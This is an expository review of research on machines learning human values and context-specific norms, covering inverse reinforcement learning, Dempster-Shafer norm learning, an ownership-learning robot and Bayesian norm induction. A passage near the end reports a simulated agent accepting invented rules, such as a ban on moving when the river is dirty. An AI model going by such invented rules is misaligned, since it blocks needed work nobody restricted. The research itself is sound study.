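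The test shows that values learned in one task can guide behaviour in another once someone has decided which features correspond, but not whether they guide it correctly. Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. They mention one reason to expect a mismatch, which is that Maasai men in East Africa play an economic game about trust differently when researchers describe it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People may therefore not carry a value from one setting into another that looks similar to an outsider.

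### Features, stakes and scale

The researchers chose the 18 features by judgement and adjusted them according to training results. This limits the agent, because it cannot learn a value that its features do not express. But named features make the reward function easier to inspect. The researchers could see, for example, that both groups valued onions in the pot highly, and that the Latino players' reward function gave more value to an onion on the shared counter. Features that a machine discovers might apply more widely, but people might not be able to interpret them.

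The stakes were also low. Participants received a fixed payment, about $2 for ten minutes on the main recruitment site, so a player who shared lost only points. Oliveira and colleagues accept that the group difference might change if sharing cost money. Still, much everyday helping takes only a little time, as when a care worker stops to fetch a resident's glasses, and the game may be a reasonable model of that kind of help.

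The study covers two groups and one kind of helping. Rajesh Rao, its senior author, told the University of Washington that the approach should scale with larger and more varied datasets from each culture. It may, but the experiment shows little about how much data that would take. The agents learned from nearly 3,000 traces of one decision in one kitchen, whereas three-year-olds can infer a norm from seeing a single action.

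### When an average stands in for a culture

The agent trained on Latino players learned the average behaviour of 110 people who take part in paid online studies. This average, like the average weights in the welfare model, is not itself a norm. Players could not scold each other for sharing too little, so the data do not show whether the agent learned a preference or a norm.

Treating individuals according to such an average would be stereotyping. A care robot that assumed a Latino resident would gladly give up a turn with the television would often be wrong, because the two groups overlapped so much. Oliveira and colleagues claim only that the agents reflect their groups' average behaviour. They also warn that an AI could learn a group's prejudices in the same way, and suggest filters on what it learns and does. Someone would have to decide beforehand which of a group's practices the filters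 should stop the AI from copying.

A different approach groups people by what they choose. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask each person which of two courses of action they prefer, and which one better serves each of several values. Their algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights on those values best predict that person's answers. It then adjusts each group's weights to fit its members and repeats both steps.

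The researchers tested the algorithm on 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights and 28 simulated drivers with 14 sets. The learned groups predicted about 97% of the firefighters' preferences and 91% of the drivers'. The algorithm usually found four groups of firefighters and four to six groups of drivers, so it merged simulated people with similar values. Grouping people by their values avoids treating ethnicity as a value system. However, the algorithm needs answers from each new person before it can place them in a group, and nobody has yet shown that it works on real people's sequences of actions.

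### Why behaviour does not determine reward

The other cook called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed, but none of the 18 features records the call. Some players may have shared because they wanted the other cook to do well. Others may have cared only about their own score but found it hard to ignore a request, or may have shared once and continued out of habit. All of them would have left onions on the counter, and IRL would have inferred that they all valued what the other cook had.

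The difference between these explanations matters in the donation game, where nobody asks for anything. A player who shared only on request would probably keep the money, but the agent trained on that player would donate. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in transport research, describes the general problem: when a model omits relevant circumstances, the learned reward can end up reflecting people's beliefs and constraints. Adding a feature for the call and running some rounds without the call would help separate generosity from compliance.

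Even with complete features and perfectly rational players, many reward functions would still fit a person's behaviour, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that more data alone cannot settle which one is right. For instance, if a designer added a bonus for approaching the counter and an equal penalty for leaving it, an agent that counts future rewards at full value would act as before. The value of a single feature may therefore depend partly on which reward function the training happened to find, which is a further reason for caution about using 0.27 in another task.

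Real players also make mistakes, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Players shared 476 of the 2,958 onions, or 16%. Suppose each onion was a separate choice, made by the rule from inverse planning, in which a higher β means more careful choices. The probability of sharing is then:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (value of cooking − value of sharing)))

Three very different players fit the same data:

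| β | Value of cooking minus value of sharing | Predicted sharing | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 16% | Clearly prefers cooking but chooses erratically |
| 10 | 0.165 | 16% | Slightly prefers cooking and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −1.65 | 16% | Prefers sharing but tends to choose the worse option |

The last player is absurd, but still consistent with the 16%. A more plausible case could affect the comparison between groups. If two groups both valued cooking 1.65 more than sharing, but one had a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.5, the first would share 16% of its onions and the second 30%. An observer who assumed both groups were equally careful would wrongly conclude that the more erratic group was more generous. The researchers could check for this by comparing how often each group wandered or took a long route to its own stove.

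Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the word "planner" for the process that turns a person's goals into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Observing the person in more situations does not narrow down the reward function, since a planner can specify what the person does in all of them.

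It would be natural to reply that a learner should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that some of the simplest are useless:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always makes the worst choice.

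Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include facts about human error, such as how far an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a realistic explanation barely lengthens it, so simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but do not prove it, so the claim remains a plausible conjecture.

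Two reward functions can predict the same human behavior and still lead an AI to act differently. In physics, by contrast, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, as the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. Suppose a care home resident spends every afternoon alone. One robot infers that the resident likes solitude, and another infers that the resident wants company but is bad at seeking it. Both robots predict that the resident will spend afternoons alone, but only the second will knock on the door to offer company.

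### Narrowing the possibilities

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. An AI would need assumptions of this kind too. This qualifies the comparison with children. They may absorb values by watching others, but they must interpret what they see using assumptions they did not get from watching.

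One remedy is to include likely errors in the model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both what players in a repeated game want and how they decide, allowing for a tendency to repeat earlier actions, short-sighted planning and lapses. Applied to the cooking game, this approach could attribute some of the sharing to habit, though the players in that study were language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites research in which modelling people's systematic errors improved estimates of their rewards. A learner still has to know which errors to include. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that much research expects errors to disappear with more data, and asks whether a learner can identify a lasting bias from behaviour at all.

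Evidence about how people reach a decision can also help reveal their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think he is ahead because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Someone who could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which goal she had, provided they could interpret what they saw.

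A machine can also ask for the evidence it lacks. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first learns from unguided demonstrations, then requests more demonstrations focused on the features it is still unsure about. It uses these extra demonstrations mainly to learn about those features, since people may pay less attention to the rest. The cooking-game researchers could have asked players to show what they would do if the other cook never called for help.

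In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first teach the system what each value means in practice. They do this with comparisons between courses of action, such as which of two routes is more comfortable and by how much. They then use IRL to estimate from an agent's behaviour how much weight it gives each value. The comparisons let people's judgements replace some of the hand-built features.

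The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose choices were not distorted by planning errors. It recovered the weights almost exactly for firefighters who balanced following professional procedure against saving lives whatever the consequences. It was less accurate for drivers on a road network modelled on part of Shanghai. The table shows the result for one driver.

| Value | Driver's true weight | Learned weight |
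|---|---|---|
| Sustainability (low fuel use) | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency (short travel time) | 0.67 | 0.447 |

The learned weights produced the same routes as the true ones, so more observation of this driver on these roads could not have corrected them. The error arose because faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry looked like one who cared about the environment. When the researchers compared randomly chosen pairs of routes, including poor ones that the driver would never take, the learned weights still predicted the driver's preference 95% of the time. The mistake would matter more if the two values conflicted, for example if a new road were fast but used a lot of fuel. The system would need to observe the driver choosing between the two values, or ask, to learn which one the driver holds.

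## Robots that learn which behaviour suits which place

The cooking agents used the same values in every kitchen. A care robot would often need to change its behaviour between rooms, because talk that suits the dining room disturbs people in the library. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that robots need a human-like capacity for norms, in which each setting brings its own norms to mind. With Vasanth Sarathy and others, they then studied how people represent such norms and built an algorithm to learn them.

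### What people allow in different places

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments with photographs of eight everyday scenes, such as a library, a cave and a restaurant. In the first, 100 online participants each saw four scenes and had a minute per scene to type actions. Some listed what people are allowed to do there, some what they are not allowed to do, and others what they are supposed to do.

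Participants agreed on a few central permissions and usually thought of those early. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions listed reading and 68% listed studying. For the jogging path, 87% listed running and 87% listed walking. Like prescriptions, permissions were mostly specific to one scene. Of the 56 most common permissions (seven for each scene), only five appeared in more than one scene.

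In the second experiment, 360 participants judged 14 actions for each scene they saw, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. The table shows how often the participants asked about permissions said an action was allowed.

| Scene | Actions from its own list | Actions from other scenes' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 99% | 43% |
| Jogging path | 99% | 75% |
| All eight scenes | 97% | 66% |

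Only 32% of participants in the first experiment listed being quiet as allowed in the library, but almost everyone in the second experiment accepted the library's listed actions. How often people mention a norm is therefore a poor guide to how many accept it. A robot also shouldn't treat every action missing from a scene's list as forbidden, since participants allowed two-thirds of the actions taken from other scenes.

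Participants agreed less on prohibitions than on prescriptions, and recalled prohibitions more slowly. Chi (2021), in *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts*, reports that the two also differ in how specific they are to a context. Prohibitions also vary in strength, which a yes or no answer doesn't capture. In four studies in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people consistently rank "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden".

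### A norm with an interval attached

Sarathy and colleagues represent a norm as a context, an action and a label (obligatory, permitted or forbidden). They give each norm an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end measures the evidence for the norm, and the distance from the upper end to 1 measures the evidence against it. The width of the interval is the portion committed to neither side. The table shows their library example.

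| Norm | Interval | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permitted | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Talking is obligatory | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Talking is forbidden | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

According to Malle and colleagues, a norm labelled as an obligation should give the robot a goal, one labelled as a prohibition should stop a plan, and one labelled as a permission should let the robot pursue a goal it already has. They argue that a system that has only learned to behave appropriately, as the cooking agents had, cannot state which norm it is following or recognise that two norms conflict.

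### Dempster-Shafer theory

The intervals come from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory starts with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Suppose a care robot has to learn whether the home forbids or permits food in its library.

For each piece of evidence, the robot distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, among "forbidden", "permitted" and the set containing both. Mass on the set of both represents ignorance because it favours neither answer. Ordinary probability has no such option, so the robot would have to divide all the weight between the two answers.

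Belief in an answer is the mass that supports it specifically. Plausibility is all the mass that is compatible with it. For a set of answers A:

Bel(A) = sum of the masses of all sets contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of the masses of all sets that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

A carer tells the robot that food is forbidden, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that the carer is reliable. It therefore assigns 0.6 to "forbidden". An unreliable carer's statement is not evidence either way, so the robot assigns the remaining 0.4 to the set containing both answers. Belief in "forbidden" is then 0.6, and its plausibility is 1.

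Dempster's rule combines independent sources. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the answers their sets have in common. Where the sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, K. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it sums to 1 again:

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) for all A and B whose overlap is C] / (1 − K)

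A second carer, whom the robot trusts equally, also says that food is forbidden. The robot learns nothing only if both carers are unreliable, and the probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Belief in "forbidden" therefore rises to 0.84, and its plausibility stays at 1 because nobody has disagreed.

Then a resident says that food is permitted. The robot puts 0.5 on "permitted" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The rule gives four products:

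| | Resident: permitted (0.5) | Resident: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Carers: forbidden (0.84) | Conflict: 0.42 | Forbidden: 0.42 |
| Carers: uncommitted (0.16) | Permitted: 0.08 | Uncommitted: 0.08 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 gives 0.72 for "forbidden", 0.14 for "permitted" and 0.14 uncommitted. Belief in "forbidden" is now 0.72 and its plausibility is 0.86.

A single probability would not show whether the robot has heard too few people or has heard people disagree. The midpoint of this robot's interval is 0.79, but a robot that had heard from just one carer, with a reliability of 0.58, would have an interval from 0.58 to 1 and the same midpoint. The robot with one informant needs more of them. The robot that heard the resident should find out why people disagree, since the ban might apply only to staff.

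Even the interval does not show that the informants now disagree. The resident's objection narrowed it from 0.16 to 0.14 because the rule discarded the conflict. A designer could have the robot also store K, the measure of that conflict, and ask when K is as high as 0.42.

### Learning from people's answers

The algorithm that Sarathy and colleagues built uses belief and plausibility but replaces Dempster's rule with a weighted average. Each norm starts with an interval from 0 to 1, meaning complete ignorance. The algorithm then takes one person's answers at a time:

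new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given this person's answer

It updates plausibility in the same way. The weights p₁ and p₂ sum to 1 and determine how much the algorithm relies on what it has already learned. A "yes" pulls both ends of the interval towards 1 and a "no" pulls them towards 0, so the interval shrinks with every answer.

The researchers gave the algorithm 30 participants' answers about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Four of the actions, including running and washing hands, were on both lists. The intervals moved towards the share of participants who had said yes in each place, so the algorithm learned that running is acceptable on the path but not in the library.

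Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, then simulated two agents moving from a library into a boardroom. One always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the doorway and counted what it learned there towards both rooms. The table shows some of their final intervals for whether an action is permitted.

| Action and place | Participants who allowed it | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure at the doorway |
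|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Drinking, library | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.89 |

The agent that knew its location remained completely uncommitted about drinking in the library, as it should have. All its other intervals contain the participants' actual rate of approval. The unsure agent confused the rooms and used the doorway evidence twice. As a result, its four intervals for talking and walking are narrower, meaning it was more confident, but they all miss the actual rate.

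The width of the agent's uncertainty intervals evidently depends on how many answers it has processed, and agreement among participants affects only where the intervals lie. For the agent that knew its location, all the intervals are between 0.36 and 0.38 wide, whether 42% of participants allowed the action or 100% did. If each answer has a weight of 1/30, for example, 30 answers shrink any interval to (29/30)³⁰, or 36%, of its original width. Sarathy and colleagues instead attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among participants.

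With many more answers, the interval for talking in the library would narrow to almost a single point around 0.42. The robot would then know that the community is divided, but would still have to decide whether 42% approval makes talking permissible.

The algorithm learned from answers about whether an action is allowed, although the researchers describe this as learning from observation. If it learned from conduct, it would treat a person who is reading as endorsing reading, and a person eating beside a "no food" sign as evidence that eating is allowed. The format lets designers set a weight for each source, so they could give the sign more weight than the eater. The tests on human data gave every participant equal weight.

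### Learning from what people say

People's statements about norms are often ambiguous and sometimes insincere. Olson's doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), uses Dempster-Shafer theory to handle both problems. Olson classes every behaviour as obligatory, optional or impermissible. Suppose a friend who lives among the Flarps, an imaginary people, tells a visitor that "you don't have to wear shoes in public". Wearing shoes is then not obligatory, but it could be either optional or impermissible. Olson assigns the statement's mass, meaning its weight as evidence, to those two possibilities together, without dividing it between them.

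The friend spoke freely, so the visitor rates this statement 0.9 reliable. Later a barista who has just been scolded by the boss shouts at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor suspects that the barista spoke under pressure and rates this evidence only 0.3 reliable. Combining the two pieces of evidence with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.86 that the Flarps do not regard shoes as obligatory, with a plausibility of 0.96.

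To act on this interval, a system must decide whether to accept the norm. Olson's system accepts a norm when the interval's midpoint is at least 0.9, a threshold the dissertation calls arbitrary. The visitor's midpoint, 0.91, is just above it. In the library example, the two carers' statements would have produced a midpoint of 0.92, so the robot would have accepted the norm, then withdrawn that conclusion after the resident's objection.

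Olson proposes five requirements, or axioms, for any method of combining testimony:

- Statements that agree strengthen each other.
- The order in which the learner combines statements makes no difference.
- Neither does the way it groups them.
- Counting the same statement again adds nothing.
- No speaker completely overrides another.

Dempster's rule meets the first three axioms. To meet the others, Olson keeps a record of which statements the system has already counted and requires every source to leave some mass uncommitted. A further axiom forbids the system from ever accepting two contradictory norms, and Olson proves that any threshold above 0.5 guarantees this. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of statements.

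If its weights stay constant, the averaging method counts later answers more heavily, which breaks the requirement that order should not matter. That may be an advantage in a care home whose customs change. Under Olson's axioms, a remark from ten years ago counts as much as an equally reliable one from this morning.

The theory depends heavily on its reliability ratings. Olson suggests that hearers estimate how often they themselves would speak sincerely in the speaker's position, but acknowledges that a machine has no such experience. A talkative person can also distort the result. If a robot rated a resident only 0.3 reliable but counted ten remarks as independent evidence, its belief would reach 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. Olson proposes counting only each person's latest statement.

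Olson tested the theory in a software system called Companions, using 109 norms from questionnaires on the difference between morality and convention. After learning the norms, the system answered all 109 questions correctly. When Olson reversed the norms and gave the system no built-in moral rules, it accepted all 34 immoral norms. The test was easy to pass because the questions covered behaviours the system had just been taught about, and Olson rated every statement 0.9 reliable. At that rating, a single unopposed statement has an interval from 0.9 to 1, which already passes the threshold. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the system weighs speakers who disagree.

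### Belief functions or Bayesian probability?

Olson objects to Bayesian inference mainly because it needs prior probabilities for what people believe, and a newcomer has no basis for them. Giving every answer an equal prior treats ignorance as knowledge that the answers are equally likely. Ordinary probability also turns weak support for a claim into support for its opposite. If the chance that the barista thinks shoes are obligatory is one in three, the chance that the barista doesn't must be two in three, even if nothing the visitor has heard suggests this.

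A Bayesian can reply that a learner can distinguish ignorance from disagreement if it assigns a probability to every possible share of the community that might accept a norm, instead of using a single probability. If it starts with all shares equally likely, its average estimate is 50% acceptance, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. After 100 answers that split evenly, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation falls to 5 points.

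This learner still needs a prior, but a reasonable prior matters less as answers accumulate. Priors can also be useful, as the experiments with three-year-olds suggested. A robot that starts every norm with the interval 0 to 1 ignores everything it learned in other care homes. Belief functions also need a reliability for every source, which may be just as hard to justify as a prior.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out a well-known difficulty that belief functions have with sharp conflict. Suppose one informant puts 0.99 on "obligatory" and 0.01 on "optional", while another puts 0.99 on "impermissible" and 0.01 on "optional". Combining these with Dempster's rule gives complete certainty that the behaviour is optional, even though both informants considered that very unlikely. This happens because the rule discards the 99.99% of the mass that is in conflict, leaving only the answer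 that neither informant ruled out.

Defenders of the rule can answer that the inputs are at fault. Each informant gave the other's answer no chance, and a Bayesian who accepted both reports would reach the same conclusion. Olson's requirement that every source leave some doubt deals with this case. If each informant leaves 0.1 uncommitted, the result is 0.47 for "obligatory", 0.47 for "impermissible", 0.01 for "optional" and 0.05 uncommitted.

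Milder disagreement causes a problem that this remedy does not solve. Suppose 17 people say that food is forbidden in the library and 13 say it is permitted, and the robot rates each of them 0.6 reliable. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.975 in "forbidden", because it treats the 30 people as independent witnesses to a single fact, so a lead of four is almost decisive. That makes sense if the question is whether the manager has banned food, but it is badly misleading if the community simply disagrees. An average, which would show 57% saying "forbidden", describes that disagreement better. A Bayesian must also choose between asking about a single fact and asking how opinion is divided, and getting that choice right probably matters more than which mathematics the robot uses.

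### A robot that learns who owns what

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) describe a system that learns norms that depend on who owns an object. The system uses ordinary probabilities, and they ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. If a cleaning robot picks up a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot has to learn that Casey owns the mug, that it must leave this mug alone, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

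The system stores norms as explicit rules, such as "throwing an object away is forbidden if anyone owns it". When a person forbids an action that no rule covers, the system looks for a rule that forbids it and wrongly forbids as few other actions as possible. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly, and the system adds conditions to that rule if it contradicts examples the system has seen.

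The robot estimates who owns each object from the object's position and colour and from who handled it recently. It can also use Bayes' rule to infer ownership from being stopped. Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that someone owns a mug, and someone stops it from throwing the mug away. If its only relevant rule protects owned objects, it infers that the mug has an owner. If there is also a 50% chance that some unrelated rule protects the mug, the probability of ownership rises only to 0.3 / 0.65, or 46%.

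An unexpected prohibition might mean that the robot is wrong about who owns the object or about the rules. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to set priors over rules, so they used a rough test. The system looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the instructions it has received contradict its current rules. Otherwise, it revises its estimate of who owns the object.

They tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three rules for it to discover. The table shows how accurately the learned rules predicted which actions were allowed, averaged over 100 trials. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58%.

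| Share of permissions given | Ownership known | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

When the system had less information or ownership was uncertain, the rules it learned often differed considerably from the true ones, even when they predicted fairly well, so they could fail when new objects arrived. In another simulation, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and people corrected its mistakes as it went. It averaged 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a system that never learned.

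The evidence from the physical robot is a video of three scenes, with Tan and Brawer as the users. In one, Baxter reaches for a red object and hears, "No Baxter, that's mine!" It then leaves the other red objects alone too, correctly guessing that they belong to the same person. Later a second user orders it to throw away one of the first user's objects, and it refuses. When the second user claims to be the object's only owner, the robot throws it away. A thief could make the same claim, so a robot in a shared home would need to judge whether to believe it, a problem Olson's theory is meant to address.

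The video shows the parts working together on a real robot, but Tan and colleagues did not measure how it performs with people who had not helped build it. The other projects were further from everyday use. Sarathy and colleagues used online participants' judgements of photographs. Olson also built a chatbot that followed users' privacy rules correctly in 1,536 artificial dialogues, and was still collecting real conversations. *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023) focuses on behaviour trees, which organise a robot's checks and actions into a branching plan, and also discusses unsolved challenges. In a working care home, a robot would also have to recognise where it is and what people are doing, information that the researchers gave the learning algorithm as labels.

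## Newcomers who infer a community's rules from its conduct

The algorithm that learned library norms learned them from people's answers about what is allowed. A newcomer often has nobody to ask and sees only what people do, which is usually poor evidence of prohibitions. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that partly solve this problem. Each agent assumes that the others may be following a shared set of norms, and it knows what they would like to do. When they pass up something they want, the agent can infer that a norm may be the reason.

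### Why restraint is evidence

Suppose a newcomer to a village sees a tree of ripe fruit beside the path. If there is no rule against picking, a passer-by picks some with probability 0.8. If there is a rule, 90% of people comply and the rest act as if there were none, so a passer-by picks with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and walks on with probability 0.92.

Each person who walks on therefore multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.92 / 0.2, or 4.6, and each person who picks multiplies them by 0.08 / 0.8, or 0.1. A newcomer who starts with a 5% probability that there is a rule and sees three people walk on raises that probability to 84%. If a fourth person then picks, it falls to 34%. One violation shifts the odds more than one act of restraint, but it doesn't disprove the rule, since some people break rules.

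The result depends heavily on what the newcomer assumes about desire and compliance.

| Chance of picking without a rule | Share who comply with a rule | Probability of a rule after three walk on | After a fourth person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 27% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 59% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 87% | 6% |

When people leave fruit unpicked, that is strong evidence of a rule against picking it only if they want the fruit. How often a newcomer expects people to obey rules matters mostly when someone does pick the fruit, because a newcomer who expects near-perfect obedience stops believing the rule exists after one violation.

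Being wrong about what people want can mislead a newcomer more than having too little evidence. Suppose there is no rule against picking the fruit, but it is sour and only 30% of villagers pick it, while the newcomer still assumes that 80% would. After seeing six of 20 passers-by pick it, the newcomer would be 99% sure that a rule exists. Watching more people would strengthen this false belief, because a picking rate of 30% is closer to what the newcomer expects with a rule than without one.

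### How people separate norms from desires

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), Tan (the Zhi-Xuan of the later paper) and Ong tested whether people reason in this way by showing 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, may or may not ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy.

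Some participants estimated how likely people were to act in each way, given their desires and the norm. The researchers used these estimates to set the parameters of several models. Other participants saw what each character did and then judged how likely the norm and the desires were. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and those judgements, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model assumes | Returning trays | Littering |
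|---|---|---|
| Norms shape desires and also affect actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by shaping desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

People evidently combined evidence from different characters' actions. They thought the norm was less likely to exist after a violation, and more likely again if the onlooker objected. In the littering story, the model in which norms work only through desires failed because it attributed the litter to Avery's wish to drop it, and so gave the norm too high a probability.

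The evidence for the model in the first row is mixed. Participants' estimates supported it in both stories, since they said that a norm changes what people want and also what they do when their desires stay the same. But in the tray story, this model predicted judgements no better than one that ignored norms. Many participants were also sure of the norms before anyone acted, which made it hard to detect whether compliance raised their confidence. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a setting where people would have no idea what to expect.

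### Adding norms to a game

The later agents face such a setting. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan start from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act step by step, their actions together change the situation, and each receives a reward that represents its own desires. They turn it into a norm-augmented Markov game by adding three things:

- Norms. A norm ν is a function that assigns 1 to an agent's history of situations and actions if the history breaks the norm, and 0 if it does not.
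- Beliefs. Each agent has a prior probability for every norm that the others might nearly always follow, and updates it as they act.
- Costs. C(ν) is how much an agent minds breaking the norm ν.

An agent's reward then becomes:

reward with norms = own reward − Σ over norms [P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(history)]

The penalty for breaking a rule is internal, like a conscience, because nobody in these experiments punishes anyone. If a fruit is worth 1 and the penalty is 1, an agent that is 84% sure of the rule still gains 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 by picking the fruit. The formula also keeps desires separate from norms, as in the second row of the table above, although the 2019 results suggest that people do not separate them.

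The agents live in a small simulated world built with Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games. They eat apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain and more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps. An agent normally collects apples while obeying the prohibitions. When an obligation is triggered, the agent plans how to fulfil it instead.

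Working out the best plan for every possible combination of norms would take too long, so an unsure agent uses one of two shortcuts. With thresholding, it obeys only the norms it considers at least 95% probable. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. An agent that is 84% sure of the fruit rule would ignore it under thresholding and obey it 84% of the time under sampling.

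### Learning one norm at a time

The researchers gave the learner a list of 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, each with a prior of 5%. Any combination of them might be in force, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ possibilities. The learner avoids this by updating each norm separately, as if it were the only one:

new P(ν) ∝ P(others' actions | ν is the only norm) × old P(ν)

To compute the likelihood, the learner calculates how valuable each available action would be to the agent it is watching if that norm held. It then converts these values into probabilities with the exponential rule from inverse planning. The learner assumes that the others know the norms for certain, so it doesn't need to infer what each of them believes.

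Updating each norm separately makes the calculation feasible, but it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a rule against picking fruit and a rule against touching trees could each explain why the three villagers left the fruit alone. Separate updates raise the probability of each rule to 84%. A full calculation would allow for the fact that if one rule holds, the other isn't needed to explain the villagers' behaviour. If having both rules restrains people no more than having one, this calculation gives a 47% probability for each rule and a 91% probability that at least one holds.

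### What the newcomers learned

In the first experiment, a newcomer spent 300 steps among three experienced agents that followed two prohibitions and three obligations. It learned most of these five norms in that time, whereas earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error needed millions of steps. The table shows the newcomer's progress, averaged over 13 runs. A norm counts as accepted once its probability reaches 95%.

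| Steps completed | Real norms that it accepted | Accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had accepted about four of the five real norms and roughly nine others. Some of the extra norms were harmless near-copies of real ones. For example, an agent that must clean the river when it is 30% dirty must also clean it when it is 40% dirty. Other extra norms were invented. The newcomer often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the other agents had just kept it cleaner than that. Obeying this rule would stop an agent from moving when the river most needed cleaning.

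When only one real norm was in force, the newcomer still accepted about nine false ones, so many of the false norms probably came from the setting and not from misreading the real norms. The researchers also placed the newcomer among agents with no norms. They reported that none of the norms it accepted were real, but this had to be true in a group with no norms, and it doesn't show how many false norms the newcomer accepted.

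The newcomer also missed a real norm. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the map, and they often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the obligation, and after 300 steps it was only 40% confident that the obligation existed. People readily accept that a duty can exist even though it is hard to fulfil.

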